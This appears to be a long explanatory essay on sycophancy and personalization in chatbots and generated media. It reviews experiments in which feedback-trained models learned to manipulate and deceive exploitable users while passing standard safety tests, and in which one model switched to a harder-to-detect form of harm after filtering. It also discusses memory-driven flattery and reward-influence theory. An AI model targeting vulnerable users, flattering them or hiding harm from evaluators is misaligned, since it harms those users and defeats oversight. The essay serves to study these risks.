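Averages can hide rare harms, as in OpenAI's A/B test. If a model behaves badly with only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing no bad ones. Standard safety tests can be even more likely to miss the behavior, because their questions usually don't describe the user and so leave out the cue that triggers it.

Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their trained models. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of the users in therapy conversations were exploitable, the scores showed no difference from before training. They compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input, although nobody had deliberately put this one in the model.

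The two remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the public tests. A company that relied on those tests would have concluded the problem was under control. Using a second language model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage the user from making one, which is harder to detect.

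### Later experiments

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were exploitable. The researchers measured how much more harmful replies to those users became than replies to the rest.

Larger models targeted exploitable users less in therapy talk (rank correlation between size and targeting of −0.84) but more in advice on actions (0.81) and political questions (0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to two differences between the settings. The therapy prompt described the model as a therapist and stated the user's vulnerability outright, and larger models seem to take more care when given such information. In the advice setting, the model had to infer from the style of a message that the user wanted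 validation, and larger models were better at inferring this and exploiting it.

The larger models' restraint came from their safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it earned a top rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model that never wrote a harmful reply had no such reply to learn from. Their paper is newer than the original experiment, but most of their models are not, because they came from a 2024 study. We don't know whether current large models would behave the same way.

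These models all had some cue to the kind of user they were dealing with. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a model with almost no such cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to improve the mood of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The share of these validation-seekers ranged from 0% to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether they were at fault.

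Before training, the model told 34% of at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that figure about the same. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points, so it would reach roughly 50% if half the population were validation-seekers. The model could still tell at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it had become more willing to side with anyone. Asking it to be honest hardly helped. The figure rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty and by 13 points for those who didn't.

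Training with hidden goals had given everyone the same extra leniency, but when the model could see users' goals during training, it learned to personalize its judgments. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was harder on at-fault posters with other goals than it had been before training.

Like the original, both papers relied on simulated users. The closest evidence from real users is in *Who's in Charge?*, which found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, roughly a sixth of the 2% in the experiment. A vulnerable person also doesn't necessarily reward harmful replies. Potentially disempowering conversations received above-average ratings, which suggests that the incentive is real, but the study did not test whether training on those ratings would teach a model to target anyone.

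Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but those platforms also attract people who want an intimate companion, and nobody outside the companies can tell what effect the training had.

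### Memory and long conversations

A chatbot may also become more sycophantic without further training when it receives information about a user. Researchers can test this by asking the same question with and without the information.

Jain and colleagues used real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked everyday questions of a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. In every case, Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile based on those conversations. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

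| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

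For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Other results also suggest that the models weren't tailoring their agreement to the person. Unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the two models where the researchers checked, sycophancy didn't depend on how accurately the model understood the student's personality.

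The results were different for politics, where the students rated how closely explanations of policy matched their own views. Having the conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the inference was very accurate. This is personalization in the strict sense, because the model needs information about the user's views before it can echo them.

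*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a larger study by researchers at Meta, gives stronger evidence that the content of a profile matters. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement, each for a particular invented person. Placing that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. The effect of the matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

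The average is much smaller than Jain's largest figures, but the studies used different models, questions and definitions of sycophancy. The Meta team's matching profiles also had an advantage because each message was written with its profile in mind, while a real memory profile would often be unrelated to the question.

Bensal and colleagues, who work for the AI company Writer, tested three commercial memory systems, called Mem0, MemOS and Zep. In their simulated conversations, a user expressed a mistaken belief and an assistant replied. Later, a model received a question on the same subject, along with either the full conversation or the notes that the memory system had kept. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer the user's mistake implied. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

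| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral questions came from stories in which people largely agree about the right action, so respect for the user's values can't easily explain the difference. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction of notes, which tends to keep what the user believed and drop the assistant's correction. Mem0 stored an average of only 1.3 notes per moral conversation. When the simulated assistant challenged the user instead of being supportive, the error rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also admitted the mistake, it fell to 6.9%. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation or summarizing the whole history reduced the problem.

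The notes could also improve answers. When the user was right and the model was initially wrong, notes led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions. The model seems to give stored beliefs a lot of weight whether or not they are true.

Other tests show that a user's factual beliefs are not the only information that can influence a model's responses. *PersistBench* (2026) found that stored memories can also lead a model to flatter a user's identity or defer to expertise the user claims to have. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model will go along with a supposed memory that it never stored. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave nine models randomly generated details such as a user's age, education and personality. The models became more emotionally attuned to the user, but the effect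 on their independence of judgment depended on the role they played.

Memory could also help a model learn to treat users differently if companies train on ratings from conversations that include stored notes about the user. The notes would give the model the kind of information that, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, made the difference between targeting certain users and being lenient with everyone. OpenAI has said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. That is consistent with this kind of training, but the notes could have had the same effect without it.

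## Why fitting each person could outdo mass-market products

A chatbot that treats users differently won't necessarily appeal to them more than one designed once for everybody. The main reason to expect that it might is a piece of arithmetic that applies equally to shoes. Let a(i, x) be how strongly item x appeals to person i. Then

average over i of ( max over x of a(i, x) ) ≥ max over x of ( average over i of a(i, x) )

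Giving each person their own favorite item produces at least as much average appeal as giving everyone the single item with the highest average appeal, because nobody likes the shared item more than their own favorite. The two averages are equal only if one item appeals to everyone as much as their own favorite does, and the gap between them depends on how much tastes differ.

### A worked example

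Suppose that chatbots differ in only one trait, such as how much they joke, and that each person has an ideal amount, t. A chatbot with amount x has an appeal to that person of 10 − (x − t)², which is 10 for a perfect fit and falls as x gets further from t. Suppose also that people's ideal amounts have a variance of 4, which puts a typical person about 2 units from the average.

The best shared chatbot jokes at the average of people's ideal amounts, and its average appeal is 10 − 4 = 6. Fitting the chatbot perfectly to each person would raise this to 10. The gap equals the variance of people's ideal amounts, so if that variance were only 0.25, the shared chatbot would already average 9.75.

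A company has to estimate t from a person's reactions. Suppose each reaction points to t with a random error of variance 16, which makes any single reaction a poor guide. After n reactions, the best estimate gives a weight of n/(n + 4) to the average of the person's own reactions and the rest to the population average. The average appeal is then

10 − 16/(n + 4)

| Reactions observed | Weight on the person's own reactions | Average appeal |
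|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 8 |
| 12 | 75% | 9 |
| 60 | 94% | 9.75 |

Four reactions bring half of the possible gain, but raising the score from 9 to 9.75 takes 48 reactions. The weights matter a lot early on. A company that relied only on the person's own reactions would score −6 on average after the first one, and would need more than four to beat the shared chatbot. Careless personalization can therefore be worse than a good product made for everyone.

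Mass-market companies also rarely sell only one version of a product. If ideal points follow a bell curve and people pick the version that suits them best, two well-placed versions give an average score of about 8.5, and four give about 9.5. For a single trait, a short menu such as mild, medium, hot and very hot provides most of the possible benefit of individual fitting.

### Better fitted or stronger

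Suppose everyone also wants as much praise as possible, each unit of praise adds one point of appeal, and a chatbot can deliver at most five units. The best shared chatbot and the perfectly fitted one both give five units, so the shared one averages 11 and the fitted one scores 15. The gap is still 4, so praise adds nothing to the advantage of personalization. The same is true if praise matters far more to some people than to others, as long as nobody wants less than the maximum.

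Animal research poses a difficulty for the idea of a personalized superstimulus. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that exaggeration works best for traits like loudness and adds little for traits like pitch. A single product can exaggerate loudness-like traits for everyone. Personalization helps with pitch-like traits, because the level that draws the strongest response can differ between people, but these traits gain least from exaggeration. If this pattern holds for chatbots, which nobody has tested, personalization would mostly make them suit people better without making them more exaggerated.

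Praise may fall somewhere in between, attractive up to a point and irritating beyond it, as the reactions to GPT-4o suggested. If that point differs between people, a shared chatbot has to limit its praise to what the least tolerant users will accept. A personalized chatbot could give each person as much as they enjoy, so here a better fit would also mean a stronger stimulus for people who like a lot of praise.

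A superstimulus must also beat its natural counterpart, and the counterpart of a chatbot's company is often a friend who already knows which jokes a person likes. Suppose a friend's company scores 8.5 on the scale above. The shared chatbot, at 6, loses easily, but a fitted one overtakes the friend after seven reactions. If the friend scores 11, fitting alone never closes the gap. Nobody has measured where real friends fall on such a scale. (A shoe in the right size is also much better than a shoe in the average size, and it is not a superstimulus.)

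### Selecting and generating

Video platforms have long personalized by choosing existing items for each viewer. But the number of items needed to cover every taste rises quickly with the number of traits. If each trait has ten levels, covering every combination takes 100 items for two traits, a million for six and a billion for nine. A generator can aim directly for the desired combination, even if no one has made an item with it before. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes the boundary between selecting and creating items as progressively blurring.

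Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied this idea to video in an X post about Google's video generator Veo 3. Blockchain.News' *Veo 3 AI Video Generation* (2025) dates the post to June 2, 2025. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes him arguing that TikTok can only wait for people to make videos and then decide which ones to show each person. He called this combination of human creators and ranking algorithms "a very, very poor optimizer", but said it is good enough that people are already addicted.

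A generated video, by contrast, comes from a neural network whose weights engineers can adjust by gradient descent, making repeated small changes that raise a chosen score. Karpathy suggested the score could be engagement, clicks on ads or even the dilation of viewers' pupils. Adjusting only the text prompts might be enough. He expected the result to be far more powerful than existing platforms and was "not so sure that we will like what 'optimal' looks like".

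Gradient descent may work on the generator, because engineers can calculate how a small change in a weight alters the pixels, but they can't calculate how altered pixels change the time someone spends watching. For that they need either a great many trials on real viewers or a reward model, which may give high scores to videos that bore people, as happened with Meta's emoji-filled characters. Karpathy's argument also doesn't by itself favor personalized videos over mass-market ones, because an engineer could use the same method to make one video that appeals to as many people as possible.

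Another reply is that existing catalogues are already vast. *Generative Recall, Dense Reranking* (2026) notes that video platforms host billions of videos, enough to fill every combination of positions on nine traits. If the variance of 4 in the worked example were spread evenly over six traits, and a million items covered the space evenly, the nearest one would appeal to a viewer only about 0.1 points less than a perfect fit. Uncertainty about the viewer lowers appeal much more. With six traits to learn and equally noisy information about each, it takes 72 reactions instead of 12 to reach an average appeal of 9.

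Real catalogues are less even than that, because people make videos for large audiences and leave unusual combinations of tastes thinly covered. A generator's advantage should be largest for people with those tastes, or for content that depends on private details, such as a comedy sketch about the viewer's sister. Nobody knows how many traits matter. To halve the squared distance to the nearest item, a catalogue has to grow about eightfold if there are six traits and about a thousandfold if there are twenty.

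### What selection and generation have added

Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, too few to have one for every combination of four traits with ten positions each, which would take 10,000. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used the viewing histories of two million users to estimate how changing Netflix's recommendations would affect engagement. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce engagement by 12%, and recommending titles at random would reduce it by 16%. Going back to the method Netflix used a decade earlier, which was already personalized, would reduce it by only 4%.

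These numbers come from a statistical model, though its predictions agreed well with an experiment that changed what users saw (a correlation of 0.86). They also apply to a case where the catalogue stays available, so viewers with poor recommendations can still search for what they like. The loss would be larger if Netflix showed everyone the same film.

Matching titles to viewers helped most for titles of middling popularity, which appeal strongly to a sizable group but not to everyone. This is expected, since a title that everybody likes gains little from finding the right audience. In an experiment described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations replaced hits that suited a viewer poorly with less popular titles that suited them better, and engagement rose.

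Further gains over a mature system tend to be small. *GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix model that composes each user's whole homepage from existing titles. The model raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24%, which the paper calls substantial.

A test at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, comes closest to a direct comparison of selection and generation. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. A model reads a user's history and predicts a code for the subject and style of video likely to interest them. The older system used such codes to look up an existing ad, while the new one passes them to AI agents that plan the pictures, sound and effects and make a new ad.

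Ad revenue rose 1.87% compared with the older system. Cheng and colleagues credit the whole rise to generation, but in their results, improving the codes while still selecting existing ads raised revenue by 0.90%. That leaves about one percentage point for generation. Even that gain may not come from fitting ads to each person, because no group saw newly generated ads that were the same for everyone. New ads might earn more just because they are new or better made.

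On a platform of this size, one percent can be worth a lot of money, but it is much smaller than the leap Karpathy expected. The test was also a limited version of his idea. Each video takes about 180 seconds to make, so the system stores finished videos and shows them to other users with matching codes, or shows the nearest available video when there is no match. It therefore fits groups of similar people more than individuals. An ad also has to sell a particular product, whatever the viewer would most like to watch.

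### Speed, cost and scrutiny

A chatbot can collect reactions much faster than most mass-market products. A film studio spends months on a film before learning how an audience responds, while a chatbot gets a reply within seconds and can change its next message. The students in Jain and colleagues' experiment sent an average of 90 messages in two weeks. If each message were as informative as one reaction in the worked example, 90 would be more than enough to reach an appeal of 9.75.

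Speed also helps mass-market products. If a million people react once each, a company learns the average ideal point almost exactly but learns little about any one person. Fitting an individual requires repeated reactions from that person. A chatbot gets them through conversation, while a chocolate maker mostly has no way to collect them.

Companies can already generate text for one person cheaply enough to offer it free. Video started out much more expensive. In mid-2025 a minute from Veo 3 cost $21 without sound and $45 with it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fun With Veo 3 and Media Generation*. An hour with sound would have cost $2,700, and not every attempt was usable. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the writer Cal Newport doubted that OpenAI's video app would last, because TikTok is much cheaper to run.

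Costs can fall quickly. *TurboDiffusion*, a 2025 paper listed in Gwern's *'video generation' directory*, reports in its title that it speeds up one common type of video model by 100 to 200 times. If prices fell a hundredfold, the hour would cost $27. Showing an existing video to one more viewer would still cost far less, so a company would have reason to share generated videos between similar users, as Kuaishou does.

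Personal content also escapes scrutiny that mass-market products face. Anyone can buy a chocolate bar and analyze it, and critics and parents can watch the same television program as a child. When a chatbot writes something for one person, usually nobody else reads it. The public saw GPT-4o's absurd praise in April 2025 only because users posted it.

Mowshowitz worries more generally about a "further shattering of the cultural commons". Less scrutiny removes one way for people to notice and complain about harmful items, though it doesn't make any item more appealing. Companies could compensate by giving samples to outside researchers, although samples can miss rare harms.

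### What the persuasion experiments found

Few studies have directly tested whether content fitted to each person is more appealing than the best version made for everyone. Some persuasion experiments come close by randomly assigning people to a personalized or a generic AI. They measure changes of opinion instead of enjoyment or return visits, so they are indirect evidence about superstimuli.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another human or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the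 debate.

Compared with a human opponent who had no such information, personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81%. GPT-4 without the information raised them by 22%, which could be due to chance. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 tests the effect of personalization most directly. The paper originally reported that the personalized version was significantly more persuasive (P = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) replaced this result in September because of a calculation error.

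After the correction, personalization raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the confidence interval ran from about 3% lower to 128% higher (P = 0.07), so the true effect could be zero or very large. Salvi and colleagues now say this comparison can't establish an advantage for personalization, and attribute the uncertainty to the small number of debates in each condition. Human debaters who received the same information did slightly worse than those who didn't, though that difference may also be due to chance.

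*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, gives a more precise answer. It had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue, and tested three ways of personalizing the conversations. The first added the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, to the model's prompt. The second fine-tuned the model on conversations that came with these details and nine facts about each person's demographics and politics. The third trained a reward model on the same information and used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies.

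Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than 1 point. The effect is probably real, but it is small next to the 9.4 points by which an average conversation moved people. Changes that were the same for everyone did much more:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of three methods | 0.43 |
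| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model for persuasion, on open models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. That may explain why personalization added so little. If nearly everyone responds to more claims, adding them works like praise in the example above, and a generic model can do it for everybody. Many of the extra claims were also false. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

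Other studies have mixed results. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Argyle and colleagues found that personalization added only modestly to a well-made generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values beat generic ones, and large studies in which tailoring added little. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), language models outperformed people at donation appeals across levels of personalization, so their advantage over people doesn't seem to depend on personalization. The evidence is also limited. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly implemented personalization.

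These experiments may underestimate how much fitting can do. A model can infer little about what someone finds moving or funny from their age and party, and most of the conversations lasted minutes, while a companion system can draw on months of talk. The generic models also adapted to what people said, so the experiments measured only what a profile added to conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering a person's own objections, which is a form of personalization, and some from the conversation being longer.

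A chatbot's appeal can also change without a matching change in how well it persuades. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. *LLM-Generated Ads* cites a study in which people rated personalized stories by GPT-4 as more engaging than generic stories by AI or humans. That supports the argument more directly than any result on political opinions, although a high rating for one story doesn't show that people would want more such stories.

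### Too little data about one person

Some approval signals are far too rare for fitting a model to one person. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's replies get a heart, so collecting 12 hearts from one user would take about 12,000 replies. Kuaishou had a similar problem with clicks and purchases, which Cheng and colleagues call "sparse and delayed", so it supplemented them with predictions from its existing ranking models.

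A company can partly make up for this with data from other people. Zielnicki and colleagues trained one model to predict what any Netflix user would want next from their viewing history, instead of estimating each user's tastes separately. When a new user watches two obscure Korean thrillers, the model can use what it learned from everyone else who watched them. This works less well for people with unusual combinations of tastes, who are also the people a generator should help most. A chatbot can also ask users what they want. One message such as "stop agreeing with me" may be as informative as dozens of reactions, provided the user knows what they want and the chatbot complies.

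Tastes also change. In the one-trait example, suppose a person's ideal point drifts at random by about one unit every 15 reactions. Average appeal then levels off at about 9, however long the company collects data, because older reactions reflect tastes the person no longer has. A system that gives more weight to recent reactions can follow the drift but has less data to use. Zielnicki and colleagues' model allows for changing tastes by updating its summary of a user as the viewing history grows.

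### When the system changes the taste

In the example so far, a company can only discover a person's ideal point. If people's tastes respond to what they see, the company can also raise appeal by moving that point towards the content. This could shrink the advantage of personalization. If everyone's ideal point moved halfway towards the average, the variance would fall from 4 to 1 and the shared chatbot would average 9.

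Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze the problem mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed rule for scoring an AI's actions. In their version, the score of action a depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change after every action. Simplified slightly, a system that counts each reaction as it comes in maximizes

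total reward = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

where θ₀ is the person's state at the start, θ₁ the state after the first action, and so on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks or similar signals implicitly use this formula.

In one example, an AI can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one, so it scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. Over ten steps the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. By this measure, the best policy whenever there are more than two steps is to keep showing Bob conspiracy theories, although his original self would never have wanted to see any.

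Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this case, but not if he already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns what he likes. The AI would then keep him believing in them, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". In their example, a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them. A personalized reward model could lock in a user's preferences in the same way.

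Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. The analysis shows what a sufficiently capable optimizer would have an incentive to do, not what any deployed system has done, and the numbers in Bob's case are invented. Mass-market products change tastes too; for example, people can get used to very sweet drinks.

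Ratings of a personalized product rise whether the company learns a user's taste or changes it, so it is hard to tell from ratings alone which has happened. To find out, researchers could randomly assign new users to a personalized or generic version, wait some months, and ask both groups to rate the same unfamiliar items. Learning alone would leave the two groups with similar tastes, so a difference between their ratings would suggest that the personalized version had changed what people like.

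## Generated images and video made for one viewer

A chatbot can fit its next sentence to one person with almost no extra computation, but fitting a picture or video to one viewer takes a slower loop that uses more computation. A generator makes several candidates, the system measures how the viewer responds, and an algorithm adjusts the process so that the next candidates resemble the successful ones. Neuroscientists have run this loop in monkeys, using the responses of single brain cells. The products that OpenAI, Meta and Kuaishou have described contain parts of the loop, but none runs all of it for an individual viewer.

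### How the loop works

The prompt is the easiest thing to change between rounds, since an algorithm can rewrite it without access to the generator's internals. The latent code, a list of numbers that the generator turns into an image, gives finer control because a small change in the numbers usually makes a small change in the image. Changing the generator's weights takes the most data and affects everything it makes afterwards.

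The search can work by trial and error. A genetic algorithm, for example, starts with random codes, shows the resulting images and records the responses. It keeps the codes whose images got the best responses, mixes their numbers, adds small random changes and repeats the process.

An idealized example shows why this can beat choosing from existing images. Suppose each image has a code of 4,096 numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the response is a weighted sum:

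response = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆z₄₀₉₆

Here the z's are the numbers in the code and the w's are the viewer's sensitivities, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The best of a million random images would score about 4.9. A random code has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) of about √4096 = 64. A code of the same length whose numbers were proportional to the sensitivities would score 64, if a search could find it. Real responses level off long before that. The advantage also disappears if few features matter. With six numbers instead of 4,096, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is less than the 4.9 scored by the best image in the catalogue. Nobody knows which case is closer to a person watching videos.

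Companies describe several different arrangements as personalized. In generation on request, a user types a prompt and gets a clip. In a ranked feed of generated clips, users make the clips and a recommender selects which ones each person sees, as TikTok's does with filmed clips. In generation optimized for one viewer, the system uses that viewer's responses to its earlier output to determine what to make next. Only this last arrangement is a full case of a personalized superstimulus, and only if the result draws a stronger response than its natural counterpart.

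A user who generates images or video on request can end up running the loop by hand, judging each result and rewording the prompt until one pleases them. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the engineer Thomas Dimson said he had made about 11,000 clips on OpenAI's video app Sora. But a person who rewords prompts by hand gets tired, and can see from the prompts what they have been asking for.

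### Images evolved for single neurons

In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues reported using the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys to guide image generation. They recorded how fast a neuron fired while the monkey looked at generated images, and a genetic algorithm produced new images from those that had made it fire fastest. The evolved images made neurons fire faster than large numbers of natural images did. Some looked like animals or people the monkeys knew, and others looked like nothing in particular.

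The generator could produce such odd results because its makers had trained it to turn the internal activity of an image-recognition network back into pictures, according to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a 2021 follow-up. This training let it combine contours, spots, colors and textures in ways that don't form any object. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated the method more systematically, using units in artificial networks instead of neurons because the same experiments on living cells would have been prohibitive.

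The evolved image is a superstimulus for the neuron, as the black-and-white egg is for the plover. But a neuron doesn't want anything, and its firing may tell us little about the animal. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* points out that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. An image that makes it fire faster may just exaggerate a curve or texture that all three contain.

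The monkeys also got drops of juice for keeping their eyes on the screen, so their looking doesn't show that they liked the pictures. To show compulsion, an experimenter would have to let a monkey choose, as Tinbergen's birds could choose which egg to sit on. The test would be whether the monkey kept returning to the evolved image even when that meant giving up food, rest or time with other monkeys.

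### Faces generated from brain responses

Michiel Spapé and colleagues at the University of Helsinki tried something similar with people in 2021, using their individual tastes in faces. According to Technology Networks, a generator made hundreds of artificial portraits, and 30 volunteers viewed them one at a time. The researchers asked them to pay attention to faces they found attractive and recorded their brain activity through scalp electrodes. From these responses, the system estimated which features appealed to each volunteer and generated new portraits to match.

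The volunteers then judged the new portraits alongside control images without knowing which were which. Wells reports an accuracy of 83% in the magazine Inverse. In the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, Spapé concludes that it is possible to generate images based on personal taste.

That seems right, though the 83% figure alone doesn't show how personal the portraits were, because a face that nearly everyone finds attractive would also score well. The clearest check would be to show each portrait to the other 29 volunteers and see whether they liked it less than the person it was made for did.

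The brain recordings may also have added less than they seem to. The instruction made attractive faces the targets, and people's brains respond distinctively when they spot a target of any kind, so the electrodes may have recorded roughly what participants would have reported by pressing a button marked "attractive". The result is still useful for personalization, since a company could use a like button instead of electrodes.

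The experiment also ran the loop only once. It estimated what a volunteer already liked, but didn't test whether a more extreme face would do better or compare the portraits with attractive real people. Attractiveness ratings measure liking, and someone can rate a portrait as beautiful without ever thinking of it again.

Image generators have become much better since these experiments. The Helsinki team used a generative adversarial network, while most current video generators use a diffusion transformer, which starts with noise and removes it step by step from the whole clip at once. A better generator widens the range of images and video available to the feedback loop, but it doesn't make a person's response easier to measure.

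### Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app on September 30, 2025, alongside the video model described in *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025). Users typed prompts to make short clips with sound and scrolled through a ranked feed of clips by other people.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) says the company wanted its ranking to favor "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling", so the algorithm predicted whether a user would like a clip and want to make their own version of it. It could draw on likes, comments, remixes, general location and, unless the user switched this off, ChatGPT history. Users could also tell the feed what they were in the mood for. The feed used this information to choose clips for the viewer, not to generate them.

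Dimson, who had worked on Instagram's ranking algorithm, told Sequoia Capital that companies have a natural incentive to optimize for "blind consumption" because it makes money. Sora's team tried to resist this by interrupting long viewing sessions with suggestions to make something. Soon after launch, users were generating almost seven million clips a day. Nearly everyone who got into the app made a clip on their first day, and returning users made one about 70% of the time.

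Most people didn't keep using Sora, however. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), a review published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the app's downloads at more than 12 million. It cites an estimate from the analytics company Sensor Tower that fewer than 8% of users remained at day 30, compared with over 30% for top consumer apps. By January, downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app reached about a million users and then dropped to around 500,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* specifies that these were daily users.

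OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product ended on April 26. A spokesperson cited the company's focus and growing demand for computing power, in a statement quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. At launch, OpenAI had committed to discontinuing Sora if most users, looking back over six months, didn't feel it had made their lives better and the company couldn't fix the problem, according to a passage Messina quoted on Product Hunt. In explaining the closure, the spokesperson didn't mention this condition.

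*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive got "addicted" to TikTok while studying it for Sora, and deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. The full headline adds that OpenAI shut down Sora "for the same reason", but the article's summary attributes the shutdown to computing costs, and Sora's retention was too low for many people to have been using it compulsively.

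Sora's decline shows that an endless supply of new generated clips isn't enough to keep users. It is weaker evidence about clips optimized for one viewer, because Sora never made any and deliberately ranked clips for something other than viewing time.

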